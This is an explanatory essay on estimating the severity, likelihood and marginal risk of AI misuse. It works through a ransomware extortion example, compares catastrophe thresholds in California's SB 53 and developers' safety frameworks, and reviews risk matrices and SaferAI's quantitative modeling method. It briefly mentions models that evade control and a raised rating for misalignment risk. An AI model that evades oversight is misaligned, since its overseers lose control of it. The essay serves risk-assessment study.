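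Two estimates of a harm can agree on the total but differ on its components. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report quotes two estimates of what COVID-19 cost the United States. In October 2020 the economists Cutler and Summers estimated $16 trillion, including a money value for lost life and health. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, later repeated the estimate with better information and also got about $16 trillion, with a range from $10 trillion to $22 trillion. But the economic damage had turned out smaller than Cutler and Summers projected, and the damage to mental health larger. Preparations based on their breakdown would therefore have given too much weight to economic damage and too little to mental health.

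### Typical, average and worst losses

A single figure for severity also hides how much the losses vary. In the extortion example, 90% of successful attacks cost the victim $1 million. The other 10% cost $11 million, perhaps because the backups fail and the company closes for a month. The mean loss is therefore

0.9 × $1 million + 0.1 × $11 million = $2 million.

The average loss per attack is $2 million, although no victim loses exactly that amount and the typical victim loses $1 million. The expensive attacks make up a tenth of all attacks but contribute $1.1 million of the average, or 55% of the damage.

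Losses with this shape have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. (In the strict mathematical sense, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls more slowly than an exponential curve as the loss grows. The example simplifies this, since its losses stop at $11 million.)

The expected cost of 100 attacks is $200 million, but a reader given only the typical loss would expect $100 million, and one given only the severe loss would expect $1.1 billion. Neither figure would show a change in how often severe losses occur. Suppose a new model helps the groups find and destroy backups, and the share of attacks that cause the severe loss rises from 10% to 15%. The mean loss per attack rises by a quarter, to $2.5 million, while the typical loss is still $1 million and the severe loss is still $11 million. An assessor should therefore report the mean together with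 the typical loss, the severe loss and how often the severe loss occurs.

Small samples often miss the rare, expensive attacks. If one attack in ten is expensive, an assessor with ten randomly chosen case files has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing only $1 million losses and concluding that the mean is $1 million. With twenty files the chance is still 12%.

Real losses can be harder to average than this. Statisticians often describe heavy tails with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss greater than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. The mean is α*m*/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With α at 1.5, the median is about 1.6 times the smallest loss and the mean is three times. With α at 1.1, the median is about 1.9 times the smallest loss, but the mean is eleven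 times. Two assessors could therefore agree closely on the median and differ nearly fourfold on the mean, and they would need a great many cases to tell which estimate was closer. Actual losses are finite because a company can lose only so much, but an assessor who sets a ceiling on losses has to justify it, because the mean may depend heavily on it.

### Severity bands

When data are this sparse, an estimate such as $2.13 million is more precise than the evidence supports. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) present a framework adapted from a method that engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace. For new or rare events with little history, they recommend that assessors estimate likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than seek exact values like those insurers derive from past claims.

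If the severity bands are orders of magnitude, each band starts at ten times the starting value of the one below it. The assessor places a harm in a band by comparing it with reference examples, and records the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. Wisakanto and colleagues accept theoretical evidence, such as an analysis of how damage would spread through connected systems, as well as test results and experience with comparable AI systems. They want theoretical and empirical evidence checked against each other, which is sensible for severity because an assessor can construct a causal story in which almost any harm grows without limit.

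A set of bands for the extortion example might look like this, with invented entries.

| Loss to one company | What happens | Evidence that would place an attack here |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | The backups work and the company recovers within days | Invoices from the recovery firm |
| $1 million to $10 million | Sales stop for a week or more, and the company pays or rebuilds | Ransom records, insurance claims, monthly sales |
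| $10 million to $100 million | The company closes for a month and loses major customers | Annual accounts, compared with those of similar companies |
| Over $100 million | The attack spreads to customers or suppliers | A traced path from one company to the next, with losses at each |

Bands are also imprecise. The typical $1 million attack falls exactly on a boundary, so lowering the estimate by $1 would move it down a band, while losses of $11 million and $99 million share a band. Averages become imprecise too. If all we know is that 90% of attacks fall in the $1 million to $10 million band and 10% in the $10 million to $100 million band, the mean could be anywhere from $1.9 million to $19 million. If likelihood bands are equally wide, two threats with the same severity and likelihood ratings can differ in expected harm by up to a factor of 100.

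Extortion leaves records, so the assessor should keep the dollar figures and use the bands only to compare it with other threats. Bands suit novel weapons better, because the only alternative there to a rough range is a made-up number. An assessor who can't choose between two bands should give a probability for each, since picking the middle would again hide the small chance of extreme harm.

### Where the law and the companies set the cut-off

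Cut-offs determine which harms a law or safety framework covers. The main ones differ more than a hundredfold in monetary terms, and some use no figures.

| Document | Term | Size of the harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | A single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight |
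| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | For full tracking, the risk must also be plausible, measurable, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 (April 2026) | Catastrophic outcome | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects; the cyber outcomes refer to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" | Similar criteria to OpenAI's, with a scenario that testers can simulate |
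| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Catastrophic risk | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | For novel weapons, consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse |
| Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 | Significant risk and severe risk | Two grades of harm, which Google ties to lower and higher levels of model capability | The lower grade has levels for weapons of mass destruction but not yet for cyberattacks or manipulation |

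A chemical attack that killed 60 people, carried out with expert-level help from a model, would meet California's definition but fall far short of the thousands of people in OpenAI's. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would also be too small to meet OpenAI's definition. California would count it as a cyberattack only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight, so the same loss might fall outside its definition if a gang had directed the model at each step.

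Extortion shows the effect of counting losses by incident. A thousand attacks with a mean loss of $2 million would cost $2 billion in total, twice California's $1 billion figure, but no single attack would come near that figure. At that mean loss, it would take 100,000 successful attacks to reach $200 billion, the minimum for "hundreds of billions". Meta's outcome for large-scale fraud, extortion and scams can count all the attacks together, though whether $2 billion is "significant" remains a matter of judgement.

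Other events are excluded because of their type rather than their size. Google includes large-scale harm from manipulation among its misuse domains, but none of OpenAI's three tracked categories covers it. A political crisis that killed nobody could fit Anthropic's wording about destabilised systems but meet neither of California's numerical thresholds. OpenAI places nuclear and radiological threats in a less developed research category, even though a nuclear weapon could kill thousands, because it doesn't fully track even severe threats if it can't yet measure how a model would contribute to them.

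The numerical cut-offs also imply an exchange rate between people and money. California's cut-offs of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion imply $20 million per person. The lower ends of OpenAI's ranges, 2,000 people and $200 billion, imply $100 million per person. Neither document presents these figures as prices for a life, and the human and financial cut-offs need not be equivalent, so an assessor who adds deaths to dollars should avoid adopting either rate by accident.

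OpenAI says its high bar gives the gravest risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. That is reasonable as long as somebody does assess the smaller harms. A low bar catches more of them but may spread a few specialists across many threats. Outsiders can check a numerical threshold, but it can make a harm's classification depend on a single casualty, such as the fifty-first. A threshold stated in words leaves room for harms that nobody thought to quantify, but testers may have to decide for themselves what it covers. Meta, for instance, rates a model as high risk if it can exploit a "critical" flaw in popular software. It defines such a flaw partly by whether exploiting it would plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss, so testers can't apply the rule until someone has decided what "significant" means.

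### COVID-19 as a yardstick for biological weapons

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report uses natural disease to gauge the harm from a biological attack, because there are so few attacks to study. It argues that an effective attack with a pathogen would clearly be catastrophic, since pathogens have caused some of the most damaging catastrophes in history. It adds that the damage would extend beyond the deaths, citing the trillions of dollars in output that the world lost to COVID-19. The pandemic's estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths appear only in a footnote. The report acknowledges that past chemical and biological attacks have been rare and caused limited casualties, but concludes that the possible scale justifies action even if few people ever try. It leaves open how much of the damage could be attributed to AI.

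Estimates of the economic output lost to COVID-19 show how uncertain severity remains even after an event. In mid-2020 the United Nations expected a loss of nearly $8.5 trillion over two years. That October the International Monetary Fund projected a loss of $28 trillion over 2020 to 2025, and a later estimate based on the Fund's data put the loss by 2024 at $13.8 trillion. The largest figure is about three times the smallest, though the figures cover different periods and the first two were early forecasts. Grouped by order of magnitude, the three figures would fall into two neighbouring bands.

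COVID-19 shows that a pathogen can do this much damage to a modern economy with hospitals, laboratories and advance warning from other countries. It also shows that counting only deaths would miss much of the harm. Anthropic quotes a separate estimate of $10 trillion to $17 trillion in future earnings and productivity lost through school disruption.

COVID-19 can't show that an attacker could start a similar pandemic. People remember it because it spread so widely, which most outbreaks don't. Treating it as the expected result of an attack repeats the mistake of reporting only the $11 million losses. The comparison is especially weak for known agents, the subject of this part of Anthropic's report. COVID-19 reached a population with no immunity and no vaccine, while some known agents already have treatments or vaccines. NIST lists the absence of reliable medical countermeasures as a factor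 that raises severity. Much of the economic loss also depended on how governments and the public responded, which might be different next time.

The estimate could also be too low. An attacker might choose the place and time of release, which no one does in a natural pandemic. Earlier pandemics were far deadlier. Anthropic's footnote cites an estimate that the 1918 influenza killed 2% of the world's population, more than ten times the share that died from COVID-19. The next attack could also be much larger than the small ones on record. A few cases are weak evidence about rare, severe outcomes, just as ten case files may contain no expensive extortion.

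How much these doubts matter depends on the threshold. An attack a thousand times less deadly than COVID-19 would kill 7,000 to 13,000 people and still meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so for known agents the analogy can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the classification. For novel weapons, Anthropic's threshold is damage on the scale of COVID-19, so even a tenfold error would matter. The February report expects still greater damage, which no past pandemic can confirm because the claim is that deliberate design would produce something worse than nature has.

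Anthropic ranks agents that could cause a pandemic above chemical weapons because infections can keep spreading after the attack, while a chemical attack harms only the people it reaches. Anthropic argues that attackers would probably need many separate chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities a chance to detect them before the harm grew that large. It also thinks AI could remove more of the obstacles to biological weapons than to chemical ones, since many of the biological obstacles are gaps in knowledge and skill. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests, and uses their results to decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds for the combined biological and chemical category.

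The case for ranking biological threats above chemical ones is persuasive for harm on the scale of COVID-19. It is much weaker at California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, which a single chemical release in a crowded place could exceed. NIST lists such a release, in a transport hub or at a city event, among its basic threat scenarios. A developer that ranks chemical threats second because they are unlikely to kill millions would still have to assess them under California's law, and biological test results may not reveal that a model is unusually good at chemistry.

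## Estimating likelihood and the share due to the model

To turn the mean loss of $2 million per attack into a yearly figure, the assessor has to know how many attacks succeed each year. Working out how many would have succeeded without the model is harder. In Practice 1.3 of its guidelines, NIST tells developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of harm for each threat profile, and to measure the model's contribution against the tools that threat actors already have.

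Assessors following this practice consider how many malicious actors there may be and whether they are both willing and able to cause harm. They also allow for obstacles outside the developer's control, such as restrictions on physical materials, and for how well society could defend itself. These factors can change even if the model doesn't, so if companies cut back on backups, the assessor has to raise the estimate for a model released a year ago.

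In its appendix on cyber misuse, NIST recommends multiplying impact by likelihood for infrequent, very damaging events. For everyday crime, it suggests scaling the losses that the crime already causes, because it considers modelling the likelihood of each attack too difficult to be practical.

### Rare events

For a rare event, the marginal risk is

impact × (yearly probability with the model − yearly probability without it).

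GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a hypothetical case in which AI helps people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering plan an attack, and raises by 10 percentage points the share of them who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. GovAI concludes that the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. It equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

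Dividing 12,000 deaths by the increase of 0.85 percentage points implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An assessor who multiplied that number by the full 1.0% would attribute about 14,000 deaths a year to AI, including about 2,100 that would be expected without it. The error is small here because the baseline probability is small. If the baseline had been 0.8% and the total still 1.0%, the same mistake would have overstated AI's share fivefold.

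"Expected deaths" is an average over many possible years, in most of which nobody dies. A yearly probability of 1.0% means roughly one epidemic a century, or a chance of just under 10% in any given decade. The increase of 10 percentage points is an assumption about what AI might do, so the result isn't an estimate of the risk from any particular AI model. GovAI derived the probabilities from a model whose six parameters range from the number of capable and willing actors to the number of deaths, and such models need their own treatment of uncertainty.

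Anthropic also multiplied a chain of probabilities when it assessed novel biological weapons in its August 2026 risk report. According to thezvi, it gave each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and a finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for one actor. The overall estimates thezvi quotes are 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times the single-actor figures, so the calculation appears to assume ten actors. Uncertainty grows quickly in this method because multiplying two tenfold ranges and one fourfold range produces a 400-fold range.

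thezvi distrusts arguments that an event is improbable because several improbable things must happen first, and notes that this chain has only three links. He also finds the chance of use far too low, especially for accidental release. The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. A government that has already spent years on a weapons programme is more likely to succeed than a typical government would be, so using the typical government's chance of success would make the product too small.

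He also asks whether the chance of success depends on how much help AI gives. It must, and the chance of an attempt probably does too, because people are more willing to start a project they expect to finish. A single chain therefore gives the total risk for one assumed level of AI help. To find the model's share, the assessor has to fill in the chain twice, once with the model and once without it, and subtract the second result from the first.

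### Common crimes

In the extortion example, 200 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year. One attempt in twenty succeeds, which makes 100 successful attacks, and the yearly loss is

200 × 10 × 5% × $2 million = $200 million.

In practice, assessors often start with the total, using figures on attacks and costs that insurers, police forces and security firms publish, and then have to infer the separate factors. Separating them is useful because a model may affect each one differently.

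NIST describes three ways in which a model can increase this kind of crime. Automation lets a group attempt more attacks with the same resources, for instance by using a model to collect public information about each victim. Attainment means more of the attempts succeed. For example, a model can quickly tailor an email to each recipient, which may work better than sending a generic one. Accessibility means more people can attempt the crime, such as novices whom a model coaches through every stage.

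| Factor | Without the model | With the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 200 | 220 | Accessibility |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 12.5 | Automation |
| Attempts that succeed | 5% | 6% | Attainment |
| Mean loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million | None assumed |
| Yearly loss | $200 million | $330 million | |

The marginal risk is the difference, $130 million a year.

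The rise from 10 attempts to 12.5 follows an example of NIST's, in which a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the attackers' time. Suppose an attack takes *T* hours of work and the group works *H* hours a year. It can then attempt *H*/*T* attacks. If the model takes over a fraction *p* of the work and costs the group no time, an attack takes (1 − *p*)*T* hours, and the number of attacks grows by a factor of

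1/(1 − *p*) = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

The increase is 25% rather than 20% because the group spends the saved hours on further attacks, which are shorter too.

The factor grows slowly at first and then very fast. Automating half the work doubles the number of attacks, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 95% multiplies it by twenty. An assessor who puts *p* at 20% when it is 25% makes a small error, getting a factor of 1.25 instead of 1.33. But putting *p* at 90% when it is 95% gives a factor of 10 instead of 20. Estimates for AI agents that do most of an attack by themselves are therefore much less reliable than estimates for a chatbot that helps with one task.

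The three effects also multiply one another. If the model changed only the number of groups, losses would rise by $20 million. Automation alone would add $50 million and attainment alone $40 million, for a total of $110 million. The remaining $20 million of the increase arises because the new groups also make more attempts, and more of those attempts succeed. A safeguard that blocked the automation but left the other two effects in place would therefore reduce losses from $330 million to $264 million. This saves $66 million, which is more than the $50 million that automation would add alone.

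### Why the true effect may be smaller or larger

NIST's figure of 25% holds only if the model cuts the time spent on that fifth of the work to zero. If the model only halves that time, perhaps because somebody has to check its output, the factor is 1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 1.11. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that are not sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

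It also matters whose time the model saves. According to the extortion profile, the bottleneck is the two members who can work inside a victim's network. The calculation holds only if the model does 20% of those two members' work. If it writes the ransom negotiator's messages instead, the negotiator has more free time but the group still attacks ten companies a year.

NIST warns that even when a group attempts more attacks, harm may not rise in proportion. Each additional target may be harder to break into than earlier ones were on average, presumably because criminals start with the easy ones. But cheaper attacks may also attract more attackers, which would make the increase in harm more than proportional. NIST adds that automated attacks could overwhelm defenders, though it acknowledges that defences adapt. For extortion, an assessor could look for evidence of overwhelmed defenders and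 adapting defences by asking incident-response firms how many cases they turn away and how quickly companies improve their security after an attack on a competitor.

The $330 million estimate assumes that the twenty new groups succeed as often as the experienced ones. If only 2% of the new groups' attempts succeed, they carry out 5 successful attacks rather than 15, and the total falls to $310 million. If these groups previously lived on invoice fraud, an assessor estimating how much crime the model causes overall should also subtract the losses from the fraud they no longer commit.

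The model might also increase the damage done by each attack. NIST's chemical and biological appendix lists greater impact as a component of marginal risk, alongside larger actor pools and higher success rates. The extortion example keeps the mean loss at $2 million, but a model that helped groups destroy backups could raise it to $2.5 million, as in the estimate of severity. The yearly loss would then be $412.5 million and the marginal risk $212.5 million.

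All of these figures compare the same year with and without the model. This is easy to confuse with comparing the years before and after release. If losses rise from $200 million to $330 million after a release, some of the increase may come from a new payment channel or a police force that lost its funding. If losses stay flat, the model may still have added $130 million while better defences removed as much. Assessors can reduce this problem by projecting what losses would have been without the model, but the projection is another estimate.

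Evidence from real misuse has the same limitation, because investigators see only what the actor did with AI and have to infer what would have happened without it. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic tries to measure how much more harm actors caused with AI than without it, looking at the speed, scale and depth of their operations. It concludes that help across the whole chain of an attack is a greater risk than developing exploits at scale. This agrees with the arithmetic of automation, since help with many tasks gives a larger *p*. Controlled uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model, can supply the missing baseline for some tasks.

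The definition in that report also equates a boost in capability with an increase in harm, although a boost that leaves the bottleneck in place may add no harm.

### The choice of baseline

The $200 million baseline is the loss the groups would cause with the tools listed in their profile, including older AI models. Other baselines are equally legitimate and give very different estimates. Suppose the groups would cause losses of $160 million with no AI and $180 million with the best models of 2023. Suppose also that a rival company has just released a model that would raise losses to $310 million even if the developer released nothing.

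| Baseline | Yearly loss without the developer's model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $160 million | $170 million |
| Best models of 2023 | $180 million | $150 million |
| The groups' present tools | $200 million | $130 million |
| The rival's new model as well | $310 million | $20 million |

The loss with the developer's model is $330 million in every row, so the differences come only from the baseline. A developer that reports "a marginal risk of $20 million" tells readers very little unless it also names the baseline.

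The last row is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to release a model next week, because withholding the model would prevent only $20 million of losses. But if the two models are interchangeable, the rival can make the same calculation and get the same figure. Together the companies would then account for $40 million of the $130 million increase, leaving $90 million that neither counts. A regulator or an insurer would want to know the whole increase.

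A baseline of no AI avoids this gap and suits the question of how AI as a whole has affected crime. But nobody can observe that baseline any longer, at least for cybercrime, where attackers have used language models for years. A fixed past date, like the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, is a compromise. Testers could approximate such a baseline by giving a comparison group an old model, while one remains available. Reconstructing the defences of 2023 would be much harder, and an old model may do worse against 2026 defences than it did against those of its time.

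The strongest reason for a fixed date is that a moving baseline can conceal steady growth. Suppose a developer approves any release that raises expected losses by less than 10% over its previous model, and each new model raises them by 8%. Every release passes with accurate reporting, yet after nine releases expected losses have doubled from $200 million to $400 million (1.08⁹ ≈ 2.0). A developer that releases a model every two months reaches that level in a year and a half.

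Anthropic's policy partly has this problem. Between its periodic risk reports, Anthropic promises to publish a new analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. A series of small improvements, each with its own system card, might never meet that condition. The periodic reports limit the problem because they cover all public models, however small the latest improvement.

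### Marginal risk as an argument for release

Much of the debate about marginal risk began with open models, which anyone can download and run. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) objected in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that many people who warned about such models had not said what risk they added beyond that of closed models or existing technology such as web search. They proposed six steps for assessing this added risk: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, present evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons, and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

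That was a sound criticism of the studies of the time, and assessors have since adopted much of the method. But the finding describes the evidence and models of early 2024, and people can easily mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of low risk. MIRI argues that uncertainty is no reason to assume safety. GovAI calculates that even if few people are willing to attempt an attack, a modest increase in how many could succeed can produce a large expected loss, because the harm is so great.

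Developers have also used comparisons with other developers to justify going ahead. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put in place the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. In the current policy, Anthropic no longer promises to reach an acceptable level of risk regardless of what other companies do. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that, among other conditions, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.

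Each company's reasoning may be correct and still lead to a bad result for everyone, as the unclaimed $90 million suggests. In response, Anthropic requires itself to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when its marginal contribution is limited. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must also publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors', an explanation of how that comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements let readers see the argument, but they don't reduce the risk.

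In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic discusses two levels of risk for each threat. The marginal level is the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. The "absolute" level is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Under this second measure, neither of the two rivals in the example can discount its own risk by pointing to the other. But the measure assumes a hypothetical industry, and if Anthropic's safeguards are better than average, the real industry poses more risk than the measure indicates. The policy uses "absolute risk" differently, for the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards, so readers have to check which meaning applies before comparing the documents.

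### Verbal ratings

Companies usually publish likelihoods and overall risks in words. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It gave no numerical ranges for these ratings in its summary, so readers can tell that it rated the risk from novel weapons higher than the risk from non-novel ones, but not by how much.

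People interpret words for probability very differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His staff had agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951, but when he asked them afterwards what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

"Low risk" is also ambiguous because it can refer to likelihood alone or to likelihood combined with severity. The high-end estimate for novel weapons that thezvi quotes, 1 in 50 per decade, is about 0.2% a year, which most people would call a low likelihood. Multiplying it by the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States gives an expected loss of $32 billion a year, nearly 250 times the marginal risk in the extortion example, even though extortion happens every week. The comparison is rough, since the $32 billion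 is a total rather than a marginal figure and uses the top of a very wide range, but it shows that a risk described as low because it is unlikely can still have a large expected harm.

A rating can also change without any change in the central estimate. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's August report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments supported "very low" but chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. This example concerns misalignment, but the same could happen to any verbal rating, including one for misuse. Moving up a category to allow for uncertainty is reasonable, but a reader of a summary table cannot tell whether the danger grew or the assessors became less sure, and the two would call for different responses.

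### Likelihood and severity matrices

Many organisations combine the two ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, often shown by a colour. A small one might look like this:

| Yearly likelihood | Loss of $1 million to $10 million | Loss of $10 million to $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 100% | Medium | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium |

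*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that such grids can mislead, because very unequal risks can share a cell. An 11% chance of losing $11 million and a 99% chance of losing $99 million are both rated "high", though their expected losses are $1.2 million and $98 million respectively.

Matrices can also rank the smaller of two risks higher. The 11% chance of losing $11 million is rated "high", while a 9% chance of losing $99 million is rated only "medium", although its expected loss of $8.9 million is more than seven times as large. Cox found that such reversals are especially serious when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare, and that a matrix may then do worse than choosing at random. Misuse largely fits this pattern, ranging from thousands of frauds to a possible pandemic.

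Matrices are also a poor way to show how much risk a model adds. If each band covers a factor of ten, yearly extortion losses of $200 million and $330 million both fall in the band from $100 million to $1 billion, so a 65% increase would leave the rating unchanged. Rating likelihood instead of yearly losses wouldn't help, since some extortion is certain to happen every year with or without the model.

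Wisakanto and colleagues argue for broad bands because sparse data don't support precise figures, and defenders of simple scales can make the same argument. A coarse scale also makes people rate likelihood and severity separately, which they often don't do in informal discussion. NIST advises using both quantitative and qualitative assessments where possible.

Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements built into them, and he set out conditions that a sensible grid should meet. One is that every risk in the top category should be at least as large as every risk in the bottom category. The small grid above meets this condition, because a "high" risk has an expected loss of at least $1 million and a "low" risk cannot exceed that. The reversals therefore affect only comparisons with the middle category.

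A matrix is adequate for deciding which threat profiles to examine first, provided that each band has a numerical range. For the profiles that matter most, the assessor should give the probability or yearly loss both with and without the model and name the baseline. Where the evidence supports only a range, the assessor can give one for each case. Whoever approves the release can then see if the ranges overlap too much to tell whether the model makes a difference, which a single word such as "low" would hide.

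## Building a quantitative risk model

The estimate that a new model adds $130 million a year to the extortion groups' damage uses single values that nobody knows exactly, such as 12.5 attempts per group. A quantitative risk model replaces each value with a range and calculates the resulting range for the total.

SaferAI, a non-profit research group, has published one of the most detailed methods for building a quantitative risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on best practice, even though the European Union's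 code of practice tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods. The paper treats SaferAI's method as one of two leading proposals, although several of its authors work at SaferAI.

### Scenarios, parameters and a baseline

The first step narrows catalogues of attackers, targets and methods to a short list of scenarios. Murray and colleagues rate attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). Combining these levels with types of target and attack gives 560 possibilities. Analysts discard unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favour attacks that are already common and that AI is likely to help with. In one of the nine remaining scenarios, which closely resembles the extortion example, OC3 criminals lock and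 steal a small company's files.

In the second step, the analyst turns each scenario into the same four parameters as in the extortion estimate: actors, attempts, probability of success and damage. The probability takes the most work, because an attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds. SaferAI takes the steps from the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. For the extortion groups, the 5% success rate might break down as

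20% (get into the network) × 50% (find valuable data) × 50% (lock or copy it) = 5%.

If a model guides the group through the network and raises the second figure to 60%, the overall rate becomes 6%, the same as in the earlier estimate.

When attackers have several ways to complete a step, the analyst combines them with an OR gate. Suppose a stolen password works against 12% of companies and a deceptive email works against 9%, independently of each other. A group that tries both gets in with a probability of

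1 − (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 20%.

SaferAI adds a CHOICE gate for mutually exclusive alternatives. If trying one method would alert the company and rule out the other, the group's chance of success is at most 12%.

Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate and to match with a test. But an expert who estimates a larger step as a whole allows for routes that the analyst might forget to list. Experts may also imagine different methods for each small step, in which case their combined estimates would describe an attack that could never happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it.

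The third step produces a baseline value for every parameter, assuming that attackers get negligible help from AI. The inputs are crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and an expert in the field reviews the result. To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a planted error may be easier to spot than an honest estimate that is too high by a third. The public data are also incomplete, because criminals don't publish their failures and companies can report only the attacks they notice.

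### Linking benchmark scores to parameters

For the fourth step, the analyst needs measurements of an AI model that provide evidence about each parameter. Murray and colleagues call these key risk indicators. They considered uplift trials, attempts by experts to elicit harmful behaviour, and reports of real incidents, but chose benchmarks because these are cheap to repeat on every new model. They examined two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model for marking.

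The analysts kept two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must break into a practice system, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The analysts ranked the difficulty of Cybench tasks by the fastest human team's time, and that of BountyBench tasks by a set of AI-generated rankings that an expert partly checked. This step produces a benchmark for each parameter, with about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

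In the fifth step, experts estimate the parameter at each level of difficulty. The analyst asks them to imagine that criminals have full access to an AI model that can reliably solve a given task and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. In the extortion example, experts might put the chance of finding valuable data at 52% for the easiest of the five tasks, then 55%, 60%, 68% and 75%. If a new model can solve the third task but not the fourth, the analyst uses the 60% estimate without consulting the experts again.

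This makes the method quick to apply to new models and allows forecasts for models that don't exist yet. But even if the benchmark measures skill accurately, the link between solving its puzzles and committing a crime rests entirely on the experts' opinion. Neither benchmark tests deception, for example, so the estimates for deceptive emails are extrapolated from hacking performance.

### Expert elicitation

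SaferAI collects estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi method. Experts answer separately, discuss their answers, and then answer separately again. The separate first answers prevent everyone from following the most senior or talkative person. The discussion can reveal that two people understood a question differently, and the separate second answers mean nobody has to agree in public.

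For each parameter, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Letting experts state their own confidence, rather than asking for a 90% interval, is meant to reduce overconfidence. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the intervals they give with 80% confidence contain the true value. Analysts can check this with questions whose answers they already know. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises and had superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, question the experts' reasoning.

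The process takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part, and the study covered only the small-company ransomware scenario. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten parameters at five levels of difficulty, in two rounds. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

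The analysts also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group reported more uncertainty. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and its distance from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some outliers were as confident as everyone else. Without attack data, nobody can tell whether those outliers were poorly calibrated, since they may have been right.

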